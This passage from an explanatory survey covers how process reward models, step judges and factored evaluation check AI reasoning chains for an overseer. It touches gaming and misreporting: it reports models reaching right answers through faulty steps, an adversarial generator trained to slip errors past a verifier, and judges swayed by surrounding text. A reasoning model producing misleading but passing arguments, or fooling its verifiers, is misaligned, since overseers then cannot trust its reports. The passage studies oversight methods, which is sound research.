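Finally, an algorithm follows the links between steps. If a step has passed but one of its premises is incorrect, the algorithm relabels the step as an "accumulation error", Mukherjee and colleagues' term for an inherited error. Line 2 gets this label because of line 1, and line 4 gets it because of line 2. Line 3, about the lamps, has no incorrect premise, so it stays correct.

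To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset called PERL. A small Llama model wrote solutions to problems from four collections of school and competition mathematics. The researchers kept some solutions with right answers and some with wrong ones. They also had GPT-4o insert errors into some of those with right answers and adjust the later steps to match. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels for premises and errors. When two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand, they disagreed with o1-preview's premise labels in four and its error labels in five.

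Missing a premise is worse than adding an unnecessary one, because a step may be impossible to check without the missing premise. Llama 3.1 70B found 96 to 98 percent of the premises, depending on the collection, and GPT-4o found 90 to 94 percent. A small Qwen model found only 60 to 73 percent.

Mukherjee and colleagues report that checking each step against its premises, instead of against everything written so far, raised accuracy at identifying errors by 6 to 16 percentage points. Some individual results fall outside that range. A large Qwen model gained 17 points on grade-school problems, while the smallest Llama model lost 5 on competition problems.

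The gain was largest for inherited errors. These are the results for grade-school solutions with wrong answers:

| Steps labelled correctly | Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | GPT-4o, all earlier steps | GPT-4o, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 97% | 89% | 96% | 94% |
| Original errors | 61% | 75% | 48% | 55% |
| Inherited errors | 12% | 58% | 13% | 45% |

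Part of the improvement in the last row comes from dividing the work differently. A model given all the earlier steps had to recognise inherited errors itself, whereas in PARC an algorithm works them out from the links. The algorithm relies on the model's marks, so if the model misses the original error, everything that depends on it can pass as correct. Both models also rejected more correct steps when they were given only the premises.

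All these models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current models would notice that six seventeens are not 112. A newer test, in *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-5. The paper introduces ReasonDiag, a tool that extracts premises as PARC does, then looks up facts and checks the logic with formal software. On 13 long solutions with 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag found 80 percent of the errors on average, but only 31 percent of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with an ordinary prompt found 66 percent of the errors, and 43 percent of the sentences it flagged were wrong. Many of ReasonDiag's false alarms probably arose because the formal software rejects any step with an unstated assumption.

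ReasonDiag uses a green circle with a red outline to mark an inherited error, where a step appears correct but depends on something that does not. In one trial, a mathematics student with little knowledge of AI examined a 97-step solution. The final answer had a red outline, and she followed the links back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands without reducing the thousands digit. Sixteen participants rated the tool an average of 6.25 out of 7 for helping to locate errors. The rating doesn't measure how many errors they found, but it suggests that the links are useful to people as well as to algorithms.

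### Relying only on steps that have passed

PARC checks line 2 of the bill against line 1, although line 1 is wrong, and corrects the mark afterwards. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents ARES, which removes bad steps before checking the next one. If the judge marks line 1 as certainly wrong, it checks line 2 against only the prices in the question, which don't support $120.

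Judges are often unsure, so ARES works with probabilities. It starts with the information in the question as its premises and goes through the steps in order. For each step, a model estimates the probability that the step follows from the premises kept so far, and ARES then adds the step to the premises with that probability. ARES repeats this many times and scores each step by its average probability across the runs.

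Suppose the model gives line 1 a 10 percent chance of being right (another made-up figure). About one run in ten keeps line 1, and in those runs lines 2 and 4 follow. In the other runs, nothing supports $120 or $165. Line 3, about the lamps, follows from the question in every run. If the model makes no other mistakes, the four lines score 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 0.1.

You and colleagues prove how many runs are enough. For $m$ steps,

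$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs put every score within $\varepsilon$ of its true average, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. For the four lines of the bill, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, that means 220 runs. In practice, ARES needed only 3 to 31 percent as many samples as the formula requires, because many runs ask the model the same question and can share the answer.

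The guarantee covers only sampling error. If the model consistently accepts that 6 × 17 = 112, line 1 will still score high after more runs. ARES also either assumes that the information in the question is true or needs someone to estimate how likely each piece is to be true.

An example from You et al. shows what ARES adds. A system has to derive symbols from a list of rules, but it derives SG using a rule that isn't on the list. It then applies a real rule to SG. A model that checked the step that used SG against everything preceding it scored the step 1, as did a model that judged the whole chain at once. ARES scored it 0. Checking each step against only the original information also exposes the inherited error, but that method rejected a correct step earlier in the chain because it left out the intermediate steps.

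On artificial problems of this kind, ARES kept an F1 score (which balances missed errors against false alarms) of at least 0.89 in chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. On more natural solutions, the advantage mostly disappeared. With GPT-4o mini, ARES scored 0.640 on one set of mathematical solutions, and a model that judged the whole chain scored 0.643. With a small Qwen model, ARES scored below at least one simpler method on three of four datasets. You et al. attribute this to natural solutions having fewer inherited errors and to reference labels that do not always include them. When the labels omit an inherited error, a method gets no credit for finding it.

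### Marks for training, diagnosis and acceptance

Separate labels are best for diagnosis. From them, whoever repairs the bill can see that 112 should be changed to 102, that lines 2 and 4 need to be redone, and that the lamps can be left alone. The first-error rule also finds line 1, but the system would then have to redo everything after it. ARES shows which lines lack support, but it gives lines 1, 2 and 4 the same score, so it does not show which one contains the original error.

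To decide whether to accept a conclusion, an overseer needs to know whether the final step has sound support, and an average over all the steps can hide that. You and colleagues tested how often each method could pick the correct solution from a pair in which the other contained an error. Using only the final step's score, ARES picked correctly in 66 percent of cases and the other methods in 6 to 31 percent. The other methods were right less than half the time, probably because they often gave both final steps the same score. Using the average score of all the steps, a simpler method was right in 79 percent of cases and ARES in 73 percent. The final step's score is still the more natural one for a single decision about a conclusion, provided it accounts for earlier errors.

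A step that inherits an error can still be true. If the system had ended with "so the bill is over $150", that line would inherit the error in line 1, but it would be true because the correct total is $155. The overseer should treat the line as unsupported until someone has redone the sum.

The choice of marking rule for training is harder to settle because it depends on what the marks are supposed to teach. The first-error rule takes little work to apply and avoids arguments about later steps, so it is a reasonable choice for solutions that rarely recover from a mistake, but it suits long, self-correcting solutions badly. Crediting steps for local validity teaches correct technique, but when used as a reward it gives a wrong bill three points out of four. Penalising every step that uses an error avoids that problem but punishes one slip several times.

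When the budget allows, it is probably best to record separate labels and decide later how heavily to penalize an inherited error. A developer can convert separate labels into first-error marks by keeping only those up to the first error, or into exam marks by counting inherited errors as right. The separate labels can't be recovered from the three blanks left by first-error marking, or from an exam total of three out of four.

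## How are step verifiers trained, and what do their scores mean?

AI systems write too many steps for people to mark by hand, so developers train models to do it. A process reward model (PRM) reads a question and a solution up to some step, then gives that step a score, usually between 0 and 1. Developers use the scores to choose among several solutions, to abandon a solution that is going wrong, or to reward a model during training.

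To train a PRM, developers need a large collection of steps with labels. They then adjust the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$L = -\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \,\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of step $i$ (1 for good, 0 for bad) and $r_i$ is the model's score. If nine in ten steps of some kind have the label 1, the best score for steps of that kind is 0.9. So the score estimates how likely a step is to get a good label from the process that produced the labels. Depending on that process, a score of 0.9 could mean an estimated 90% chance that a person looking for mistakes would label the step good, or that another model could get from the step to the right answer.

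### Labels from people

Uesato and colleagues asked markers to find the first major mistake in a model's solution to a grade-school problem, using a reference solution for comparison. A major mistake was a step that was wrong or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. The researchers labelled every step before the mistake correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect, so each label describes the whole solution up to that point. On the shopping bill, the true line about the lamps would be labelled incorrect because it comes after the wrong price for the boxes. After removing about a fifth of the data as unreliable or ambiguous, the researchers had 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

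Uesato and colleagues also trained a cheaper verifier that needed no human markers. Every step in a solution was labelled 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The verifier's scores agreed with human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with the labels it was trained on only 77 percent of the time. They suspect that a model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

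A model can sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained only on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right answer, 12. Without a verifier, 19.8 percent of the right answers from models trained this way had a reasoning error, compared with 11.4 percent for models trained to imitate human solutions. Verifiers greatly reduced these errors. The best system had a rate of 3.4 percent, down from 14.0 percent in the best earlier work. Its verifier was trained without human step labels, but the difference between it and the systems that used those labels was too small to mean much.

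Lightman and colleagues collected far more labels, on harder problems, for the PRM800K dataset. Their labellers first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75 percent of 30 test questions. They then marked solutions written by a version of GPT-4, and could see the correct final answer but no worked solution. Most of the solutions were "convincing" wrong ones, meaning that the current PRM scored them highly but their final answer was wrong. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each, so labelling them was more useful than labelling obvious blunders. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing them at random.

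Only 14 percent of the solutions reached a correct answer, but labellers marked 73 percent of the steps they looked at as correct. An overseer judging the steps of a misleading argument faces a similar mix.

Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying the scores of its steps, which gives the probability that every step is right if the steps' errors are independent. This slightly penalises long solutions: ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, and twenty give 0.36. The solver wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and the solution with the highest score had the right answer 78.2 percent of the time. Using the lowest step score instead of the product gave 77.6 percent. Counting "neutral" steps, such as subtly misleading ones, as bad instead of good gave 77.4 percent, so their treatment hardly mattered for picking right answers in mathematics. It would presumably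 matter more for an argument like the drug report, which has no false steps for the PRM to detect.

On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM picked a right answer 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a verifier trained on final answers and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer. The two verifiers were trained on different solutions, so the comparison between them is a little unfair. The researchers therefore had their large PRM label one set of solutions in several ways and trained small verifiers on those labels. The verifiers trained on step labels still did better at every dataset size.

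The PRM also passed some errors that look reasonable, including one that a quick human reader could easily miss. In that problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up the same. The solution included only one way to succeed for each colour, giving 5 out of 30. But Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either, so the answer is 10 out of 30.

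### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so since 2023 most researchers have looked for automatic ones. Many adopted the method introduced in *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer.

The method starts with a problem whose answer $a^*$ is known, and a solution cut off after some step $s_i$. A model called the completer writes $N$ continuations from that point, which end in answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$. The step can then get a "soft" label, the share of continuations that reach the right answer, or a "hard" label, which is 1 if any of them does:

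$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*] \qquad\qquad y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for some } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the completer continues the shopping bill after a line that wrongly gives the cost of six boxes at \$17 as \$112. In six of eight continuations, it corrects the cost to \$102 and gets the right total, \$155. In the other two, it keeps the mistake and gets \$165. The incorrect line therefore receives a soft label of 6/8, or 0.75, and a hard label of 1.

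Wang and colleagues labelled the steps in about 440,000 solutions by sampling eight continuations from each step. They trained their process reward model (PRM) on hard labels, which count a step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. To check the method, they labelled 160 steps of grade-school maths solutions by hand. With four continuations from a strong completer, 86 percent of the hard labels were right. Accuracy fell with more continuations because more wrong steps were labelled correct.

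If a completer recovers from a certain mistake in one attempt out of ten, at least one continuation will succeed 34 percent of the time with four continuations and 57 percent of the time with eight. Adding continuations therefore makes a hard label more likely to mark the mistaken step correct. On difficult problems, hard labels can also mark correct steps wrong. If a completer succeeds only a fifth of the time from a correct step, all eight continuations will fail about 17 percent of the time, and the step will get a 0. Soft labels do improve with more continuations, and on these easy problems they moved closer to the human marks. But they converge on the completer's chance of success, which is a good stand-in for correctness only when the completer nearly always succeeds from correct steps and nearly always fails from wrong ones.

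The method worked for choosing among solutions. A large DeepSeek model generated 256 solutions to each competition problem, and the PRM chose a correct one for 47.0 percent of the problems, compared with 45.3 percent for a verifier trained on final answers. Wang and colleagues also found that training on their labels gave better results at this task than training on the human labels in PRM800K. They attributed this to having four times as much data, and to PRM800K containing solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those of the open models they were testing.

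### A good chance of success is not a correct step

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found how much that result depended on the task. Working on Alibaba's Qwen models, they first tried to build a PRM from continuation labels, with disappointing results. They argue that continuation labels produce a value model, which predicts future success, while a PRM should measure whether the current step is correct.

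To compare the two, they labelled the same 860,000 solutions once with continuations and once by asking a large Qwen model to check each step. They trained a small PRM on each set of labels and another on PRM800K. Then they tested the three PRMs on picking one of eight solutions and on finding the first error in ProcessBench solutions. A PRM scores high on ProcessBench only if it both finds the errors in flawed solutions and passes the sound ones.

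| Source of labels | Solutions in training | Right answers when picking from eight | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The ranking reverses between the two tests. The three differ little at picking answers, and none beat taking the most common answer, which was right 66.2 percent of the time. They differ widely at finding errors, where training on human labels worked best despite using less than a third of the data.

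Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions like the one about the face masks. When a PRM picks one of eight solutions, only the final answer is scored, so a PRM that rejects a right answer because of a bad step gains nothing and may lose a point. A more tolerant PRM scores higher. They also examined 259 solutions to olympiad-level problems in which the final answer was right but a step was wrong. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 1 percent of them, and one trained on PRM800K in 28 percent. An overseer who chose a verifier by how often it picks right answers could end up with one that misses nearly all such errors.

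The meaning of the scores also determines how to combine them. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, multiplying them makes sense. It doesn't if each score is the chance that a completer will reach the right answer from that step. If that chance is a half after each of four correct steps, the product is 0.06, although the chance of success is still a half. For these continuation scores, Zhang and colleagues found it better to use only the score of the last step. But after the last step there is nothing left to continue, so that score estimates whether the answer is right, and the PRM is evaluating the outcome. Several public PRMs had unintentionally shifted toward evaluating outcomes. Four of them gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40 percent of solutions.

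To fix this, the Qwen team kept a solution for training only if the continuation labels and the judge model agreed on where the error was. This filter kept about 40 percent of solutions, and a PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. With a larger dataset filtered the same way, their small PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and found 56 percent of the errors in the 259 olympiad-level solutions with right answers. After filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones, probably because soft labels give many correct steps less than full marks. So automatic labels can do better than the human labels of 2023 if developers check them against each other and have enough of them.

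One advantage of continuation scores is that they can flag steps that are true but misleading. The totals in the drug report are true, so a judge of correctness passes them. But a model that continues from those totals may usually conclude that the drug helps. If the known answer is that it doesn't, the totals will get a low continuation score. However, the overseer can't tell from a low score alone whether a line is false or true but misleading. The score also depends on which model writes the continuations. The same line would get a high score from a model that always checked how ill the patients were.

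One solution is to score a step's correctness separately from its potential to lead to the right answer. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the verifiers BiRM and DuaShepherd each have one output for correctness and another for potential. The line with \$112 in the bill should then get a low score for correctness and 0.75 for potential, so an overseer would know that the line is wrong but that the solver can probably recover.

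### Judges that reason before they mark

The PRMs described so far output a number directly from the text. A generative judge writes an analysis first. It receives the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, and checks the new step's logic and calculations in words. It ends with a verdict such as "positive" or "negative", which software converts to a 1 or a 0. The Qwen team used an existing model in this way to produce labels. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model specifically to be a generative judge in *STEPWISER*.

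Xiong and colleagues started by changing what counts as a step. Software usually splits a solution at blank lines, which can separate a sentence from the equation it introduces. They trained the solver to divide its work into passages that each serve one purpose, which reduced the average number of steps from 9.9 to 6.8 for the larger of their two models.

They then sampled 16 continuations after each step, and compared the success rate with the rate after the previous step. A hard label treats a step that raises the chance of success from 10 to 50 percent just like one that lowers it from 60 to 55. Their simplest alternative calls step $i$ good only if

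$$\frac{\hat{Q}_i}{\hat{Q}_{i-1}} > \gamma$$

where $\hat{Q}_i$ is the success rate after step $i$ and $\gamma$ is a threshold, such as 0.8. If all 16 continuations from the start of the shopping bill succeed, but only 12 do after the line with \$112, the ratio is 0.75 and the line counts as bad. A hard label would have passed it. If the completer still recovers 12 times out of 16 after the next line, which adds the delivery charge to the wrong price, the ratio there is 1 and that line counts as good. So these labels can treat inherited errors much as an examiner does who gives follow-through marks.

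Finally, they trained the judge by reinforcement learning. It wrote several analyses of each step and received a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched the label. On ProcessBench, the larger judge scored 60.5 with ratio labels, compared with 35.7 for an ordinary PRM trained on the same labels. Labels based on the success rate plus a bonus for progress gave slightly better results, with 61.9 for the judge and 39.7 for the PRM. With hard labels, the judge scored 53.8.

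Both the reasoning and the choice of training examples mattered. A judge trained in the same way but giving its verdict without an analysis scored 47.9. So did one that wrote analyses but trained on slightly unbalanced data (56.5 percent of the labels were positive). The second judge became too ready to approve steps, which is worrying for anyone who wants to train a judge on mostly correct arguments. The Qwen team's small PRM still scores higher than any of these, but it started from a model specialised in mathematics, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

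The judge also checked a solver's steps as it worked. Whenever the judge rejected a step, the solver discarded it and tried again, up to five times. This raised the solver's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 73.3 to 79.0 percent, compared with 76.7 percent using an ordinary PRM. The method is slow to set up, because labelling the data for the larger model took about 14 days on eight A100 processors and training the judge took another five days.

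An overseer should be careful about treating the judge's analysis as the reason for its verdict. The judge is instructed to look for explicit errors, but the labels record changes in the completer's success. The reward also depends only on the verdict, so the judge gets the same reward for a correct verdict even if its analysis identifies the wrong flaw.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no step labels. Its method, TIPS, rewards a judge only for predicting whether the whole solution reaches the right result, but the judge also gets better at checking steps. The idea is that analyses that assess the steps accurately will predict the result more often. The improvement is consistent with what Uesato and colleagues saw in their outcome-trained verifier. TIPS should work best where bad steps reliably lead to bad answers, and less well on cases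 like the face masks.

### Steps corrupted on purpose

A fixed labelled dataset contains only the mistakes that its solvers happened to make. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, generated new mistakes by training two models against each other. A generator rewrites a correct step from a worked solution to contain an error, and a PRM classifies steps as correct or incorrect. The generator gains a point if its step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, gets nothing if the PRM catches the error, and loses a point if the step is still correct. The PRM gains a point for each right classification and loses one for each wrong one. Half of the steps it trains on are unaltered correct ones, so it can't score well by rejecting everything.

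The errors became subtler over time. In a dice problem, the generator at first miscounted the odd faces. Later it took a plain average of probabilities where the problem required a weighted one.

Juneja and colleagues used the PRM to guide four solvers through five sets of mathematics problems. They report that it raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest other trained verifier, but the twenty individual results they list average about 2.3. None of the solvers improved on problems from the collection used to train the PRM. The gains came mainly on other collections, as one would hope if the PRM had learned to recognise new kinds of error.

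An algorithm labels each rewritten step as correct or wrong by comparing its wording, names and numbers, and order of operations with those of the reference solution. It could therefore label a valid but unusual step as an error, and a PRM trained on these labels could learn to do the same.

The PRM also failed to flag steps that applied a theorem without checking its conditions. In one case, it accepted a step that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose terms don't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator was too weak to invent errors of this kind. These errors are among the most important for an overseer, because the theorem is true and only an unstated premise is wrong.

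### Outside mathematics

Most of these methods need problems with known answers or worked solutions, so nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics. Liu and colleagues report in their survey that many verifiers, especially those that output only a score, do worse on unfamiliar subjects, difficulty levels and formats. A PRM that does well on competition problems may therefore be unreliable when scoring a drug report.

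*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that some newer work replaces human labels with formal verification tools. These tools can check a derivation without being given its answer, but someone still has to translate the argument into a form the tools can process. Other researchers have built step verifiers for science and medicine. *BioPRM* (2026) presents one for laboratory protocols in biology. It assesses each annotated step, identifies the type of error, and gives a separate judgement on the whole protocol, so it could reject a protocol even if it gave every step full marks.

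## Does judging each step separately protect the overseer?

The verifiers described so far usually read each step along with everything before it, so a persuasive argument can bias how they mark its later steps. A judge who has just confirmed several accurate figures, for example, may be less strict with the next step. Factored evaluation is meant to prevent this by having different judges each mark one step without seeing the rest of the argument. The overseer then combines their marks into a verdict.

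*What we do and why* (2019) describes early work on the method by Ought, a non-profit research organisation. Ought had been asking people to complete hard tasks by breaking them into easier ones. In March 2019 it began breaking down the evaluation of finished answers instead, partly because checking an answer, such as a completed Sudoku, is often easier than producing it.

For the drug report, one judge might get the hospital records and the claim that 90 of 100 treated patients recovered. Another would get only the two recovery rates and the conclusion, and estimate how likely the drug is to help if the rates are right. The second judge hasn't spent ten minutes confirming accurate figures, and can't mistake the conclusion for a summary of those figures.

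Some evidence suggests that the text around an answer affects the mark it gets. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found that simulated messages from other AI agents changed how model judges rated an identical answer. The direction of the change differed between judges, so an overseer couldn't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount from every mark. Irrelevant text can also distract a model, which is one reason Mukherjee and colleagues gave their judge only a step's premises as context.

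*Theoria* (2026) describes a system that sends each kind of step to a specialised model judge. One judge redoes calculations from scratch and looks for hidden assumptions, and another checks that a cited source exists and that the step applies it correctly. The judges' prompts include a warning that language models make things up and an instruction to find errors. Such judges tend to raise pedantic objections, so a further check examines every rejection and overrides it only if all the judge's objections are pedantic.

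### What an isolated judge misses

Factored evaluation handles inherited errors well. In the shopping bill, the judge who gets "with $8 delivery, that makes $120" has to assume that the boxes cost $112, and passes the step. This doesn't mislead the overseer if the judge who checks the cost of the boxes catches the multiplication error and the overseer rejects any argument with a failed step.

Judging each step separately works less well when a problem spans several steps. Suppose a drug report counts treated patients as recovered once they have no symptoms, but untreated patients only once they leave hospital. Two judges each check one count against the records, using the definition supplied with it, and both counts pass. A third judge, who compares the recovery rates, sees "recovered" used for both groups and has no reason to suspect that its meaning changed. Someone reading the whole report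 might have noticed.

Missing facts are even harder to catch, because the judges see only the steps that the report includes. The judge of the last line can object that the treated patients may have been less ill, but has no figures to check this.

The overseer can reduce the first problem by rewriting each step to include the definitions and assumptions it needs to make sense alone. But this shows each judge more of the argument, so judging the steps separately protects them less.

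### Ought's experiment with film reviews

In Ought's first experiments, the arguments could keep growing. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide, for example, what a critic thought of an album. Two experts who had read the whole review gave rival answers, one of them deliberately wrong, and the judge could ask up to six questions. Each question went to a new judge, who chose between two more expert answers and could ask further questions. One such tree of 42 questions ran for over two months without a verdict, although 22 people had worked on it. Ought concluded that it had not yet shown the method to be reliable.

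The follow-up, Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), used small arguments with a fixed structure about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. They then supported the claim with sub-claims and each sub-claim with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. The researchers called the result a claim tree.

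Judges did not see the review. One judge might get a sub-claim with the quotations for and against it. Another might get the main claim and its sub-claims, and be told to assume the sub-claims were true. Each judge estimated how likely the claim was to be true given that material. The researchers analysed 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones, in which at least four people had judged every step. They also had people judge the claims on their own, and one-step versions in which quotations supported the main claim directly. Altogether they collected 2,722 judgements.

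They combined the marks with the weakest-link rule, which accepts an argument only if every step passes. A step passed if a chosen percentile of its estimates was above a chosen threshold. For example, if the four estimates for a step are 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 percent, and the step passes if the threshold is lower than that.

The researchers wanted above all to avoid accepting false claims. For each version they therefore looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, above 80 percent:

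| | Bare claim | Claim and quotations | Claim, sub-claims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Recall (share of true claims accepted) | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

People who saw only the claim were guessing, with a median estimate of 50 percent for both true and false claims. So the full trees helped judges separate true claims from false ones, but also led them to reject more than half of the true ones.

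But the precision of 0.91 is fragile, because it comes from eleven accepted claims and the researchers chose the settings after seeing the data. They used the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23 percent, so a step failed if even one judge found it very implausible. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 percent, precision fell to 0.60 and recall rose to 0.50. With the median and a threshold of 75 percent, precision was again 0.60 and recall was only 0.25. Accepting every claim would have given a precision of 0.49.

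Judges of the same step disagreed widely, which is why the settings mattered so much. For most steps, they also put the chance that the claim was true above 50 percent on average, even when the expert had written it to be false.

The experiment can't show whether isolation itself helped, because no group of judges read a whole tree of sub-claims. The closest comparison is the one-step version, where the judge saw the entire small argument, and Ought found no clear difference between the two. Some judges also judged several steps of the same tree, although the researchers tried to prevent this and excluded judgements from people who said they had seen too much.

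### Why judges accepted false claims

The researchers examined the mistakes under the second pair of settings, the 25th percentile and 50 percent. They counted nine false claims that had passed, which makes precision 0.57, slightly below the 0.60 they report elsewhere. In eight of the nine, judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. Eight also involved steps too complicated to judge easily.

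One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The sub-claims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements, emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. Together they sound like the main claim, but in none of them is the reviewer glad that the *political statement* spread. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

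Isolation didn't cause that mistake. The judge of the top step could see the claim and all four sub-claims and was answering the right question, whether the sub-claims supported the claim, but didn't notice the gap. The second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations, and no sentence in the review states what the argument left out.

Another false claim does show the cost of hiding context. It was that a film features a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and various remarks in the review make that clear, such as one that mentions a college graduate. In the notation the researchers use, where $S$ is the claim, $q$ the quotation and $t$ the full text, cases like this have

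$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \qquad \text{but} \qquad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

A judge who sees only $q$ and believes $S$ is reasoning well from the available evidence. More careful judging won't help unless someone can supply the rest of $t$, and the second expert had only 200 characters to do so.

Twelve true claims failed under the same settings. Mistakes by the expert who built the argument contributed substantially in eight of those trees, and in six the evidence was too indirect for a small tree. For example, one review describes, at length and with obvious sympathy, the indignities that a character called Ruth suffers before she snaps. The paragraph makes the film sound good only when its sentences are read together.

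Ought suggested letting the second expert write explanations as well as quotations, and using larger trees with simpler steps. Explanations would address the missing evidence directly. But under the weakest-link rule, every extra step in a larger tree is another chance to reject a sound argument. If each sound step passes with probability $q$, independently of the others, a sound argument with $n$ steps passes with probability $q^n$. Ought's trees averaged 4.2 steps, so a recall of 0.42 corresponds very roughly to $q = 0.81$. At that rate, fewer than 2 percent of sound twenty-step arguments would pass.

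### How to combine the marks

Suppose that instead of passing or failing each step, judges estimate the probability $p_i$ that step $i$ is right. The overseer can then take the mean of these numbers, the minimum, or the product. A fourth option is the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product and removes most of the effect of length. Here are the results for two arguments with twenty steps each:

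| Rule | Nineteen steps at 0.99 and one at 0.05 | Twenty steps at 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Geometric mean | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.54 |

If the conclusion needs all twenty steps, the first argument is almost certainly broken, though the two means don't show this. The second argument has no obvious weak point, but its product is only 0.54 because the small doubts about its twenty steps compound.

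The product is the probability that every step is right only if the errors are independent. Without that assumption, probability theory still gives limits:

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all steps right}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

The range for the second argument is 0.40 to 0.97. The top applies if the steps are either all correct or all wrong, for example because all twenty figures come from one database that has a 3 percent chance of being corrupt. The bottom applies if no two steps are ever wrong together. The range for the first argument is 0 to 0.05, so no assumption about independence can make it acceptable. A low minimum across the steps is therefore enough reason to withhold acceptance, but a high minimum doesn't show that a long argument is safe.

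All this assumes that the estimates are good and that the argument needs the step. If the step at 0.05 is a digression, taking the minimum means rejecting a sound argument. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), which studies how models check the inputs that AI agents send to software tools, points out that taking the minimum assumes the lowest-scoring input is wrong. In a correct request, even the lowest-scoring input is fine.

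The same work combines the separate marks with a mark $w$ for the whole request:

$$s = \min\big(w,\; \min_i s_i\big)$$

An overseer could use this formula for arguments. One judge would read the whole argument, and other judges would mark the steps in isolation. The first judge could reject an argument for changing the meaning of "recovered" halfway through, but couldn't overturn a failing mark on a step, however persuasive the rest of the argument was.

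When developers use step scores to pick one of several solutions, how they combine the scores often seems to matter little. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the product of the scores with the last step's score and found little difference. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean did slightly better than the minimum, but adopted the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. The best way to combine scores also depends on what they estimate. The last step's score suits verifiers trained on sampled continuations, but Zhang and colleagues found that it does not suit those trained on marks from people or model judges.

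But these comparisons count right answers, and two rules can get the same number right while choosing different arguments. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) took sets of 32 solutions to mathematics problems, deleted a step from one solution in each set, and had a verifier score the shortened version. The chosen solution changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean for all seven verifiers on both collections of problems, by 9.6 percentage points on average. There is reason to expect this, because deleting a step with a score of 0.9 raises the product by 11 percent if the other scores stay the same.

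With the Qwen verifier, the difference was small, at one to two points. On 500 harder problems, the product picked 372 right answers and the geometric mean picked 369, but they chose different solutions to 216 of the problems. An overseer who cares about the argument should worry about the product's preference for shorter solutions, because a solution can be shortened by leaving out the doubtful step. The geometric mean reduces that preference, but as the table shows, it can also hide a broken step.

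### Splitting claims in fact-checking

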